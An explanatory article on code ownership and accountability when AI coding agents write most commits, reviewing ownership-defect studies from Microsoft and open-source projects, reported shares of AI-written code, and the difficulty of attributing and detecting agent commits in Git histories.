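# Code ownership and accountability when AI agents write most commits

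## What code ownership means and how much code agents now write

Code ownership is the relationship between a part of a program and the people responsible for it. In most organisations, a particular person or team looks after each part of a large program. They wrote much of it, colleagues consult them before changing it, and they respond when it fails. Software researchers have studied ownership mostly by counting who made which changes to a part, then checking whether those counts correlate with the number of faults.

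A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs tests and submits the result with little step-by-step direction. At some companies, agents now write most of the new code, so the code's listed owner may not have written it or read it closely. It is an open question whether such an owner still keeps faults down, still knows how the code works, and can fairly be held accountable for it.

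### From a task to a release

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses an invented example of an ordinary change. A company runs an online ordering service, and someone has filed a request to limit how often outside programs can call it. Suppose Ada, the developer in the example, gives this job to an agent. She is then the commissioning developer, the person who gave the agent the task that produced a change. The agent finishes the work in about twenty minutes over three runs, called sessions.

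During a session, a language model works in a loop with a surrounding program called the harness. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The harness sends the task to the model, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, change some lines or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the developer for permission, and sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. Ada can approve each step, or she can set the harness to accept every step while she works on something else.

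Next, Ada or the agent saves the edits as a commit, a set of changes to the code base that the version-control system (nearly always Git) stores with an author name and a date. The system keeps commits in order, so anyone can see what the code looked like on a given day and which commit last changed a given line.

The new commit does not yet affect anyone else. To add it to the team's shared code, Ada or the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add one or more commits. Other people can then review it by reading the changes, commenting, asking for alterations, and approving or refusing it. Automated tests usually run at the same stage. Accepting the pull request into the shared code is called merging, and a team can set up its hosting platform, such as GitHub, to block any merge that lacks an approval or a passed test. Finally, the team releases the merged code by building it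 into a working program and making it available to users, which may happen minutes or months after the merge.

Each of these steps once implied that a person had done it, but no longer does. An agent can write the commit and open the pull request, and review can be partly automatic. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model, Claude, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

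### What the record keeps and what it leaves out

Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the repository, for every commit. They are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a project's maintainer applies an outsider's fix. Lines in a fixed format can follow the commit's message, and one of these, the co-author line, credits other contributors.

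An agent can appear in any of these places. Robbes and colleagues found that agents appear most often in the co-author line, under a human author, and less often as the author. Some agents also add a separate line identifying the tool that generated the change. Developers can turn all of this off. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this takes one option in a settings file. The same change, made with the same human effort, can therefore appear in the history as Ada's work, joint work, or the agent's work.

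GitHub stores the approver's account and the time of approval with the pull request, not in the commit, so a person who copies only the Git history gets the authors but not the approvals. An approval also doesn't show how long the reviewer looked at the change or how much of it they understood.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, list other information that is missing when an agent does the work: which model ran, which tools it used, which session led to which commit, and whether anyone was accountable for the outcome. Even before agents, Git had no field for an author's reasons, but teams managed without one because they could ask the author. Kainan and Hershman argue that authorship, review and merge controls all relied on being able to ask, and that an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask."

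Ada is still available and can explain what she asked for, but she may be unable to explain why the code limits requests the way it does, because she did not make that choice. The harness often keeps a transcript that would help, but the commit does not link to it. Giving the agent the same task again would not replace the transcript, since a second run can take a different path.

### Four things that "owning code" can mean

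When programmers say "my code", they can mean at least four things. They may mean that they wrote it, which will always be true. They may mean that they understand it well enough to change it safely, though that understanding fades with time. They may mean that they must answer for it when it goes wrong, a duty that someone assigns and can reassign. Or they may mean that they own it legally, chiefly through copyright, which for code written at work normally belongs to the employer.

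Having to answer for something, or accountability, is the least obvious of these. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the people in the forum, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition also works well outside politics. For a programmer, the forum might be a manager, a customer, or the colleagues at a meeting after an outage.

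Bovens's definition requires more than a named owner. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record for agent-made changes with a compulsory entry for the owner, whom they describe as the accountable user. In their sample record, Ada is both the owner and the reviewer. The record is useful because it identifies whom to call, but it is incomplete by Bovens's standard because it gives nobody else the job of questioning Ada. An agent fits the definition even less well, because it can produce an explanation on demand but has no salary, reputation or promotion for a manager to withhold.

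When people typed their own code, the four meanings of ownership usually applied to the same person or team. Someone who wrote a working request limiter by hand usually learned roughly how it operated, which made them the sensible person to call when it failed. The employment contract settled who held title to the code. Exceptions arose when authors resigned, teams inherited old systems, or firms bought code from contractors. But these separations tended to come with an event that people noticed, such as a departure or a handover, so a careful manager could plan for them.

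With an agent, the separation can exist from the first day. The agent wrote the limiter, Ada or her team answers for it, and perhaps a reviewer understands it, or perhaps no one does. Legal ownership is also less certain than it was. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, which leaves room for argument about code to which a person contributed only a request. Developers can also feel less ownership of code for which they are still responsible. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites one study in which developers felt less ownership of code as the agent's autonomy rose, and another which found that agents' terms of service consistently place legal responsibility for the code on the human user.

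### How much code agents write

Anthropic has published one of the highest shares of AI-written code. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit in the United States before selling stock to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company reported in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026. Montoro adds that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, or disclose how much of this code reached users without a human revising it.

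Anthropic's earlier figure is lower and much better explained. *When AI builds itself* attributes to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic called its method conservative because the attribution has gaps and because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders had been quoting 90 per cent or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code.

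The estimated share of code written by AI can vary widely depending on which code is counted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside check by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in late 2025, examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of merged lines, but probably closer to 90 per cent of all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The merged lines matter more for ownership because merged code needs an owner for years, while a throwaway script needs none.

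The share of code written by agents also doesn't measure how much code is produced. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. So a high agent share does not show that people have stopped producing code, and the amount each engineer has to answer for has grown much faster than the percentages suggest. Montoro reports that the multiple in the October filing was more than 45 for the third quarter. Either output rose more than fivefold within one quarter or Anthropic counted differently in the two documents. A difference in counting seems likely to explain at least part of the increase.

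In April, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of new code that is AI-generated and approved by engineers at 75 per cent, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that the share was 25 per cent in 2024. Neither report gives the unit of measurement. "AI-generated" is also a wider term than "agent-written", since it can include lines that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool, although Pichai did describe the current way of working as "truly agentic". "Approved" means that an engineer accepted the code, but the engineer may have read it closely or hardly at all.

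Outside the companies, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of agents: configuration files, author and co-author lines, and pull requests from known agent accounts. In February 2026 they estimated that between 22.20 and 28.66 per cent of 128,018 projects used coding agents. Their earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15 to 19 per cent for October 2025. These figures measure the share of projects rather than of code, so a project with one agent commit among thousands counts as much as one that agents wrote entirely.

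The group's follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found that agent use was much more common in newer projects. When the researchers repeated the search in April on the older projects, they found agent use in 26.46 to 32.89 per cent. Among 12,794 projects created after August 2025, the share was 71.83 to 76.15 per cent. The lower number in each range covers projects with visible traces of agents, while the higher number also allows for hidden use. Only about 73 per cent of the new projects with agent files also had detectable agent commits, so the researchers scaled up the number of projects found through commits alone to match.

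Robbes and colleagues also measured commits. In the typical new project, close to 30 per cent were AI-assisted, against about 10 per cent in the older ones. Both figures are probably too low. The median commit under a human name added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in the older ones. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more at a time, and suspect that many of these commits are agent work with the co-author line switched off. However, the sample also favours projects that use agents, because it included only those with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a project a few months old reaches that size more easily with agents. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI coding. The 72 to 76 per cent is therefore a fair description of busy new projects on GitHub but a poor guide to software in general.

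The figures of 90 per cent for Anthropic, 75 for Google and 30 for open-source software are not directly comparable because they don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic counted contributions in one document and merged lines in another, Google gave no unit, and Robbes and colleagues counted projects. At one company, about 90 per cent of pull requests became AI-authored, but a pull request may hold three lines or three thousand. The companies can also use internal records of which tool produced what, while researchers on GitHub see only what developers leave visible. The figures do show the same trend, and Anthropic's count of merged lines is enough to establish that agents there write most of the code that somebody will have to maintain.

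Older research on code ownership is awkward to apply to agent-written code. The studies, the best known of them on Microsoft Windows, used the commit history and treated whoever had made the largest share of a component's commits as its owner. This was reasonable for human authors, because the person with the most commits very probably understood the component and expected to hear about its failures. But if agents write nine tenths of a component and every commit carries one engineer's name, that engineer counts as a strong owner, however little of the code she has read. If the commits are set to record the agent as author, the agent counts as the strong owner instead. The studies also leave open whether fewer faults in human teams went with having written the code, understanding it, or expecting to answer for it, and this distinction matters when agents write the code.

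## What the ownership studies found about defects

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) set the pattern for later research on ownership and defects with *Don't Touch My Code!*. They asked whether parts of Windows without a clear main author failed more often than parts with one. Bacchelli's lecture slides, *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, reproduce the page explaining why they expected this. They suspected that when many people contribute to a component and nobody is the obvious person to ask, communication breaks down, people pursue different goals, and the interfaces between pieces of code become inconsistent. They also had a practical reason to study ownership, since a company can change it through policy, unlike a component's size.

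### The measures

The basic measure is a developer's share of a component:

share of developer *d* = commits by *d* to the component ÷ all commits to the component

The others follow from it:

- top-owner share = the largest share that any one developer has
- minor contributors = the number of developers whose share is above 0 but below 5 per cent
- major contributors = the number of developers whose share is 5 per cent or more
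- total contributors = minor contributors + major contributors

Suppose one developer made 60 of a component's 100 commits, another made 30, and five others made two each. The top-owner share is 60 per cent, and there are two major and five minor contributors. If one person had made the remaining ten commits, the top-owner share would still be 60 per cent, but there would be three major contributors and no minor ones.

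The 5 per cent threshold is a convention. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014), which repeated the study on other programs, reports that Bird and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 2 to 10 per cent. According to the paper, a commit that changes three of a component's files counts three times, and a one-line correction to a file counts as much as a thousand new lines. The measures also miss anyone who knows a component from reviewing other people's changes to it.

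### Windows Vista and Windows 7

The components in the 2011 study were compiled binaries, the executable files, shared libraries and drivers that make up an installed copy of Windows. These are large. Another study of Vista, listed in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,404 binaries and more than 50 million lines of code, or roughly 15,000 lines per binary. Bird and colleagues calculated the ownership measures for each binary from the changes since the previous version of Windows, then compared them with the numbers of faults before release and failures after it.

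They began with Spearman rank correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree, such as binaries ranked by number of minor contributors and by number of failures. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In both versions of Windows, binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, before and after release, and binaries with a higher top-owner share had fewer. Of the ownership measures, the number of minor contributors was the most strongly related to failures, and the number of major contributors was only weakly related. Ownership was more strongly related to failures before release than conventional measures such as size were.

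A large binary is likely to have more authors and more bugs because it contains more code. Bird and colleagues accounted for this with multiple linear regression, which estimates the effects of several factors together. They started with a model containing only size, complexity and churn (the amount of code that had changed), then added the ownership measures in steps, checking how much more of the variation in failures the model explained each time. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023), the link between minor contributors and defects in Windows remained strong with all three controls in place.

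Bird and colleagues also looked at why people made small contributions to components that were not theirs. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) summarises their finding that many of these people were major contributors to a related component, where one of the two components depended on the other. For example, a developer who maintains a printing component might make a small change she needs in the graphics library it calls, although her expertise is in the printing code.

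Finally, Bird and colleagues removed minor contributions from the data used by a technique that predicts defects from records of who contributed to what. The technique's performance dropped sharply, so the minor contributions carried much of the information about where defects would be. The code itself stayed in Windows, so the experiment didn't show whether the software would have been better without those contributions. A later paper from Microsoft nevertheless describes the result as showing that removing low-expertise contributions can improve the software.

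Bird and colleagues recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully and having these contributors discuss proposed changes with someone who has contributed more to the component.

An earlier report by the same five researchers, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), compared Vista with two open-source programs, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser. Ownership was most strongly related to failures in Vista, less strongly in Eclipse and least in Firefox. The researchers concluded that the more a project works in an open-source style, the more failures depend on the size of the team and the less on how its members divide the work.

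### Files and directories at Microsoft

*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) repeated the analysis on single source files and on directories. A binary can look weakly owned even when it contains hundreds of files that each have a single author, and teams won't redesign their binaries just to give each one an owner. The study covered Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, and measured quality by counting the bug fixes linked to each file or directory.

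Most files had only one or two contributors during a release, and in the Office products one person had made practically all the commits to almost three quarters of the files. A 5 per cent threshold for minor contributors makes little sense for such files, so Greiler and colleagues raised it to 50. In every product, files with a higher top-owner share had fewer bugs, with correlations from −0.25 in Windows to −0.48 in Office 365. Files with more minor contributors had more bugs, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.50. The correlations were stronger for directories, at −0.42 to −0.65 for top-owner share.

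At a threshold of 50 per cent, a file can have at most two major contributors. Everyone else is minor, so the number of minor contributors is close to the total number of contributors. As a result, the total number correlated with bugs at 0.27 to 0.49, almost the same as the number of minor contributors.

Greiler and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out the directories with at least one bug, using only ownership measures. Typically, 76 per cent of the directories it flagged had a bug, and it found 60 per cent of all the directories with bugs. For files it found only 38 per cent, so many buggy files had ownership that looked fine. A model that used only the number of edits did far worse, and they concluded that ownership was more than a stand-in for activity. But the edit-only model's precision was exactly 0.19 for every product, which is odd for products with different bug rates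 and weakens the comparison. Greiler and colleagues also did not control for size and complexity as Bird and colleagues had.

Weakly owned files, those in which nobody had made half of the commits, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner, and they clustered in a small number of directories. Greiler and colleagues asked six engineers on Office why these files had no strong owner. The engineers said that sometimes a file was passing from one team to another, another team was reorganising the code, people had come in to fix bugs, or the design forced several teams to edit the same file. Office discourages strong ownership by having engineers move between files, with an expert on the area approving each change. The engineers worried about files that they were surprised to find several groups had been changing at once, but not about files that the team shared on purpose.

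Greiler and colleagues call the first arrangement collective ownership and the second non-ownership. Both can produce the same commit history, but under collective ownership someone is watching over the code.

### Open-source projects

The first open-source replication, published by Foucault and colleagues in 2014, had discouraging results. It covered seven Java systems, including Ant, Lucene and parts of Eclipse. For Java packages, which are groups of related files, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and faults ranged from 0.27 to 0.77 in the latest release and exceeded 0.5 in three of the seven systems. The correlation between the top owner's share and faults varied in direction. Packages with a stronger main author had fewer faults in Ant (−0.52) but more in Equinox (0.60). For single files, the correlations were close to zero.

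Foucault and colleagues then used partial correlation to measure the relationship that remained after controlling for size. The correlations for minor contributors fell to between 0.13 and 0.47. They concluded that size, not ownership, explained the faults. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the relationship was still statistically significant in three of the seven systems, though it was too weak to distinguish from chance in the other four.

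Foucault, Teyton and colleagues suspected that their earlier fault data was poor because it relied on developers mentioning a bug's number when they fixed it. For *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015), they studied seven other projects, including jQuery, Rails and Jenkins, and identified the bug fixes by hand. This time they found a clear relationship between ownership and bugs. The number of minor contributors correlated with bugs at 0.56 to 0.80, and the top owner's share correlated negatively with bugs in every project, though negligibly in one.

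But the number of minor contributors correlated with the total number of contributors at 0.90 to nearly 1.00. Between 50 and 79 per cent of the developers in these projects were never more than minor contributors to any component, so counting minor contributors was nearly equivalent to counting all contributors. When Foucault and colleagues put the remaining measures into a regression, the most important one in every project was the number of lines, changes or developers. The top owner's share added almost nothing in five of the seven projects. Some projects were small for this kind of analysis, with 16 components in one and 23 in another, so the rankings within a single project are unreliable, but the agreement between projects is more convincing.

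Other open-source evidence is more favourable to strong ownership. One study of nine systems, which *U Owns the Code That Changes* cites, found a lower risk of defects in files where the top owner's share was above 85 per cent.

### The literature review and Brightsquid

Koana and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on ownership from 2005 to 2022. An initial reading of the literature turned up 28 definitions of ownership, which made the papers hard to compare, and only nine of the papers linked to their data, which made them even harder to check. The researchers then repeated the main analyses at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists, analyzing individual files from nine of its projects.

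As at Microsoft, files with a higher top-owner share had fewer bugs, with an average correlation of −0.63. The number of minor contributors correlated only weakly with bugs, at 0.17 on average, while the number of major contributors correlated at 0.68. Taken at face value, the results for minor and major contributors contradict those of Bird and colleagues.

I think the contradiction comes mostly from the 5 per cent cutoff. Someone can have less than 5 per cent of a file's commits only if the file has more than 20 commits. Few files in small projects do, and at least four of the nine projects had five developers or fewer. Nearly everyone who touched a file at Brightsquid was therefore a major contributor to it, which explains why the number of major contributors (0.68) and the total number (0.69) gave almost the same result. One project had only 12 commits altogether, so it is hard to see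 how it could have had any minor contributors, although Koana and colleagues report a correlation for it.

The abstract of their paper also reports no strong link between bugs and the number of developers who changed a file. But that claim is based on the number of times developers touched the file, which correlated with bugs at 0.28. The number of developers correlated at 0.69, one of the highest figures in the study.

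Koana and colleagues also ran the regression. Size, churn and complexity explained 58 per cent of the variation in bugs on average, and adding minor contributors raised this to 66 per cent. Half of that gain came from one project with two developers, where the figure rose from 51 to 91 per cent. Without that project, the average gain is a little over 4 percentage points.

The table gives the range of correlations with bugs across the products or projects in each replication. "Minor" means below 50 per cent for Greiler and colleagues and 5 per cent or less for the rest.

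| Study | Component | Top-owner share | Minor contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greiler and colleagues | File | −0.48 to −0.25 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2014 | Java package, latest release | −0.52 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.74 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2015 | Group of files | −0.62 to −0.02 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.85 |
| Koana and colleagues | File | −0.89 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.93 |

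The last column is the only one in which every figure is clearly above zero. More contributors went with more bugs both in open-source projects, where almost everyone is a minor contributor, and at Brightsquid, where almost everyone is a major one. Greiler and colleagues cite similar evidence from Linux, where files that more than nine developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw. They also cite a study where adding the number of developers to a prediction model improved it only moderately, so even this measure is far from a complete guide to where the bugs are.

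### Commits or lines

Someone who wants to find the owner of a file could also ignore the commits and look at who wrote the lines that are in it now. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line, which gives a second measure of ownership:

line-based share of developer *d* = lines in the file that *d* last changed ÷ all lines in the file

A file can have one owner by commit count and another by line count. Suppose Ada writes a 900-line file by hand in one commit, and Ben then makes nine commits that each add ten lines. Ben has 90 per cent of the commits, but Ada has 91 per cent of the lines. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) describes two other ways this happens. A developer can make many commits but have no lines counted because someone else rewrote them. Or a developer can write most of a file for one release and leave it alone during the next, so a commit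 count limited to the newer release omits her.

They compared ownership measured by commits with ownership measured by lines on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. In five of the systems, the typical file had no developer whom both methods identified. The best agreement was in HBase, a data store, where the two methods had 40 per cent of a typical file's developers in common. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods cover different periods. The commit count included only work for the current release, and between 19 and 67 per cent of files had not changed during it, so those files had line owners but no commit owners. By contrast, when Foucault and colleagues kept the period the same in 2015 and weighted each developer's work by lines changed instead of files touched, their results were almost the same.

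The commit-based measures were more strongly associated with defects than the line-based ones, even after Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn accounted for other properties of the files. This is probably because new bugs tend to come from recent changes, and commits during a release record those changes. The researchers recommend using commits to plan quality work and to find someone who can fix a bug quickly, but using lines for questions of accountability, such as who wrote a piece of code or has rights in it.

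The comparison is unsettled, and researchers disagree about what an older line-based study by Rahman and Devanbu supports. Bird and colleagues described its findings as similar to their own, while Foucault and colleagues cite it as evidence for the other side, because the lines involved in bugs were often the work of a single developer. Both descriptions could be fair, since one person can write most of the faulty lines in a component that many people have worked on.

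### Whether weak ownership causes defects

All of these results are correlations, and heavy use of a component could explain both its many minor contributors and its many recorded failures. For example, if dozens of teams rely on an operating system's networking component, dozens of developers will occasionally need to change it. The component will also run constantly and in unusual conditions, which exposes its bugs. It would therefore have many recorded failures even if the minor contributors made no mistakes.

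Bird and colleagues' controls for size, churn and complexity answer part of this objection, but they do not cover how central a component is. Zimmermann and Nagappan (2006), in *Predicting Subsystem Failures using Dependency Graph Complexities*, found that the complexity of a subsystem's dependency network could predict its failures in Windows Server 2003. Bird and colleagues found that dependencies also brought minor contributors to a component. Their regression therefore omits a factor linked to both failures and the number of minor contributors, which I consider the most serious weakness in the causal reading.

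There is some evidence that dependencies don't explain everything. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, which also used data from Vista, found that measures of how the company had organised the work identified failure-prone binaries better than churn, complexity or dependencies did. But comparing two predictors is a weaker test than putting both into one model, and a central component may also have a more complicated organisation around it.

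Defects could also cause weak ownership, with buggy components attracting people who come to repair them. Engineers in Greiler and colleagues' study gave bug fixing as one reason for weak ownership. However, the main analysis excluded bug-fixing changes from the ownership measures, and including them made no significant difference, so repairs probably explain little of the pattern at Microsoft. In the Windows study, the post-release failures came after the commits, so they cannot have attracted those contributors. But a component with a long history of defects could have drawn in extra people before the release and kept failing after it.

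Another possibility is that more people find more bugs. The studies count only bugs that somebody reported or fixed, so a neglected component with one author may look less buggy than it is.

Even if dividing work among many people does cause defects, it is unclear how. The usual explanation is that minor contributors do not know the code well enough. In 2015 Foucault and colleagues counted minor contributors who were major contributors elsewhere in the project separately from those who were minor everywhere. If unfamiliarity with the project were the problem, the second group should have been more closely associated with bugs. Neither count did better than the simpler measures. Perhaps knowledge of the specific component is what matters, or perhaps the problem is coordination, which gets harder with every additional person however much each one knows.

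An experiment could settle more of this than more correlations could. A company could assign owners to some of its weakly owned components, leave similar ones alone, and compare defects a year later. None of these studies did this. Greiler and colleagues planned to track what happened when product teams acted on their results, but that would not have been a controlled comparison.

### What holds for human teams

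Components changed by more people tend to have more recorded defects, which is the safest conclusion from these studies. The relationship appeared at Microsoft, at Brightsquid and in most of the open-source projects, at every level from single files to whole binaries, though its strength varied widely. Components with a dominant author usually have fewer defects, but the Java systems include clear exceptions, and in open-source projects the top owner's share adds little information about defects beyond what size and activity provide.

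The claim that minor contributors are a particular danger has much weaker support. It rests mainly on data from Windows, where the number of minor contributors remained strongly associated with failures after controls for size, churn and complexity. Elsewhere, that number often reflected little more than the total number of contributors, or depended on the threshold researchers used to define a minor contributor.

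A manager can still use these measures to decide which code to review and test first, since a warning sign does not have to be a cause. Restricting who may change a component is a bigger step, and Greiler and colleagues advise against imposing strong ownership without understanding why a file has many authors, partly because it keeps other people from learning the code. For files where nobody seems to be accountable, they recommend finding an owner who keeps track of changes, for example by reviewing them, while others can still edit the files. That advice is sensible, but it goes further than the defect data can support.

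## Who counts as the owner when an agent is the author

The ownership measures can be applied to agent-written code only after someone decides who authored each commit. Depending on that choice, the same component can look very well owned or hardly owned at all.

### Five ways to count the same commits

In a hypothetical component with 100 commits, people typed 20: Ana 8, Ben 8 and Chen 4. Agents wrote the other 80, each in a separate session. Ana commissioned 30 of those, Ben 26, Chen 15, Dee 4, Eli 3 and Fay 2. Each of the 100 commits had one reviewer. Gil reviewed 60, Ana 25 and Ben 15.

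| Who gets the credit | Top owner | Top-owner share | Minor contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, as one author | The agent | 0.80 | 1 | 4 |
| The commissioning developer | Ana | 0.38 | 3 | 6 |
| Only people who typed code; agent commits dropped | Ana and Ben | 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| Each agent session, as a new author | Ana and Ben | 0.08 | 81 | 83 |
| The reviewer | Gil | 0.60 | 0 | 3 |

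There is a reasonable case for each row. If one model wrote all 80 agent commits, it seems natural to call it one author. The commissioning developer chose the task and is still available to answer questions about it. Dropping the agent commits leaves only code that a person certainly worked through, but it discards four fifths of the history, including everything Dee, Eli and Fay did. The argument for treating each session as a new author is that it usually begins with no memory of earlier ones beyond the code and any notes in the project. The reviewer may be the only person who read the code, although Gil, the top owner by this count, neither wrote nor commissioned any of it.

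The Windows findings would lead to opposite forecasts for the same code, depending on how this component's authors are counted. If the agent counts as one author, the component has a dominant owner and a single minor contributor, like the binaries that failed least. If each session counts as an author, it has 81 minor contributors and no author above 8 per cent, which should be alarming.

Counting lines instead of commits shifts the figures again, because agents tend to make larger commits. Robbes and colleagues found that the largest commits were almost twice as frequent among AI-assisted ones. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 60 changed lines for commits signed by Claude Code and 21 for human commits in a sample of 1,226 projects. If every commit in the example had those sizes, the agent's share would rise from 80 to 92 per cent. Ana's share as commissioning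 developer would stay at 38 per cent, because she both typed code and commissioned it.

### Reviewers as owners

The idea that a reviewer can own code is older than coding agents. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, studied six releases of two large open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. They looked only at modules (here, directories) in which every change had gone through review, and they counted work from the six months before each release. Alongside the usual share of commits, they calculated a share of reviewing:

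review share of developer *d* = sum of *d*'s portions of each review ÷ all changes to the module

Two people who review the same change each count as the owner of half of it. Splitting the change by how many comments each person wrote gave similar results.

Between 67 and 86 per cent of contributors to a typical module only reviewed changes in that period and wrote none. Many of these reviewers were senior. About half of them in Qt and a fifth in OpenStack were on the project's list of core developers.

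Thongtanunam and colleagues then sorted each module's contributors by whether they had made more than 5 per cent of its commits and whether they had done more than 5 per cent of its reviewing. Modules with defects after release had a larger proportion of people below both thresholds. Modules without defects had more people who wrote little but reviewed a lot. In a regression with controls for size, churn and how widely changes were spread over files, the proportion of people below both thresholds remained significant in five of the six releases. In three, it was the strongest factor in the model.

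This suggests that occasional authors are less of a worry if they know the module from reviewing it. But the researchers removed the number of contributors from the regression because it was so closely correlated with these proportions, so the result may partly reflect the familiar finding that modules with more contributors have more defects.

The top reviewer's share accounted for at most 6 per cent of the model's explanatory power in any release, so Gil's 0.60 is a poor guide to the risk in the example. The proportion of people with little experience of either kind is more useful, but it again depends on who counts as the author. If the commissioning developers count as authors, three of the seven people (Dee, Eli and Fay) are in this group. If each session counts as an author, the group contains Chen and all 80 sessions, or 96 per cent of the contributors.

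Thongtanunam and colleagues also defined "reviewer" differently, counting only people who had posted a comment. If Gil approved changes without commenting, their method would give him no share.

### What the commit history gets wrong

A researcher who runs the standard formula on a real project will probably mix several of these rules without noticing. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains that GitHub Copilot's agent and Devin work through their own accounts, while Claude Code commits under the developer's account. The author field therefore credits the agent in some cases and the developer who commissioned the work in others. If Ben uses Copilot and everyone else in the example uses Claude Code, Ben's share falls from 34 to 8 per cent, and Copilot becomes the component's second-largest author with 26 per cent. Ana works in the same way as Ben but keeps her 38 per cent because Claude Code commits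 under her account.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the hardest to trace. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found only 843 commits with a Codex signature up to October 2025. A separate dataset of pull requests had 814,522 from Codex by July of that year. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to squash merging, in which the hosting platform replaces all the commits in a pull request with a single new one, which can omit the agent's name.

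The default settings may be another cause. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, in a version that recommends GPT-5.5, lists the feature that adds a co-author line as off. Someone who turns it on can still remove the line with an empty setting. A researcher who posted the question *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?* on OpenAI's forum had also found no markers on Codex commits. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study because they could not identify its commits.

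Searching for Claude Code's account misses most of its commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits that way, and 850,157 when they also searched for its signature in commit messages. The larger number is still a minimum, since developers can remove the signature.

Commits can also credit an agent that wasn't used. In 2026, Microsoft set its code editor, VS Code, to name Copilot as a co-author by default. According to heise's *WTF*, several users complained that Copilot appeared on commits they had made without it. Horikawa and colleagues note that the default changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in Copilot's apparent share could come from an editor update.

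These gaps can also distort comparisons of quality, because pull requests and direct commits contain different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus checked this with Devin, which leaves traces in both. New features made up 45 per cent of its labelled pull requests but 21 per cent of its labelled commits, while bug fixes made up 27 per cent of the pull requests and 46 per cent of the commits. A study that identifies agents only through pull requests, or only through commits, could attribute to the agent a difference that comes from the type of task.

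### Detecting unsigned agent commits

If signatures are missing, the content of a change might still show that an agent wrote it. Ghaleb trained classifiers on pull requests after removing agents' names, links and templates. In a test with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the classifiers told them apart with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items found, and 1 is perfect.) Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. An earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), reached 0.97 on the easier task of telling five known agents apart. Ghaleb also found that at least 5 per cent of the pull requests labelled as human in a widely used dataset disclosed an agent's involvement in their text.

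Ownership measures count commits, though, and it is harder to tell whether an agent wrote a single commit. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits, hid the signatures, and tested detectors on projects absent from their training data. The best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human commit 86 per cent of the time. But agents wrote only 5.9 per cent of the test commits, and at that rate only a third of the commits it flagged were from agents. Among 10,000 commits, 590 of them from agents, the detector would flag about 880, including about 290 of the agents' commits, and miss the other 300.

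The true precision is probably somewhat higher. In this study, a "human" commit is one without a recognised signature, so some of the apparent false alarms may be the unsigned agent work that the detector is meant to find.

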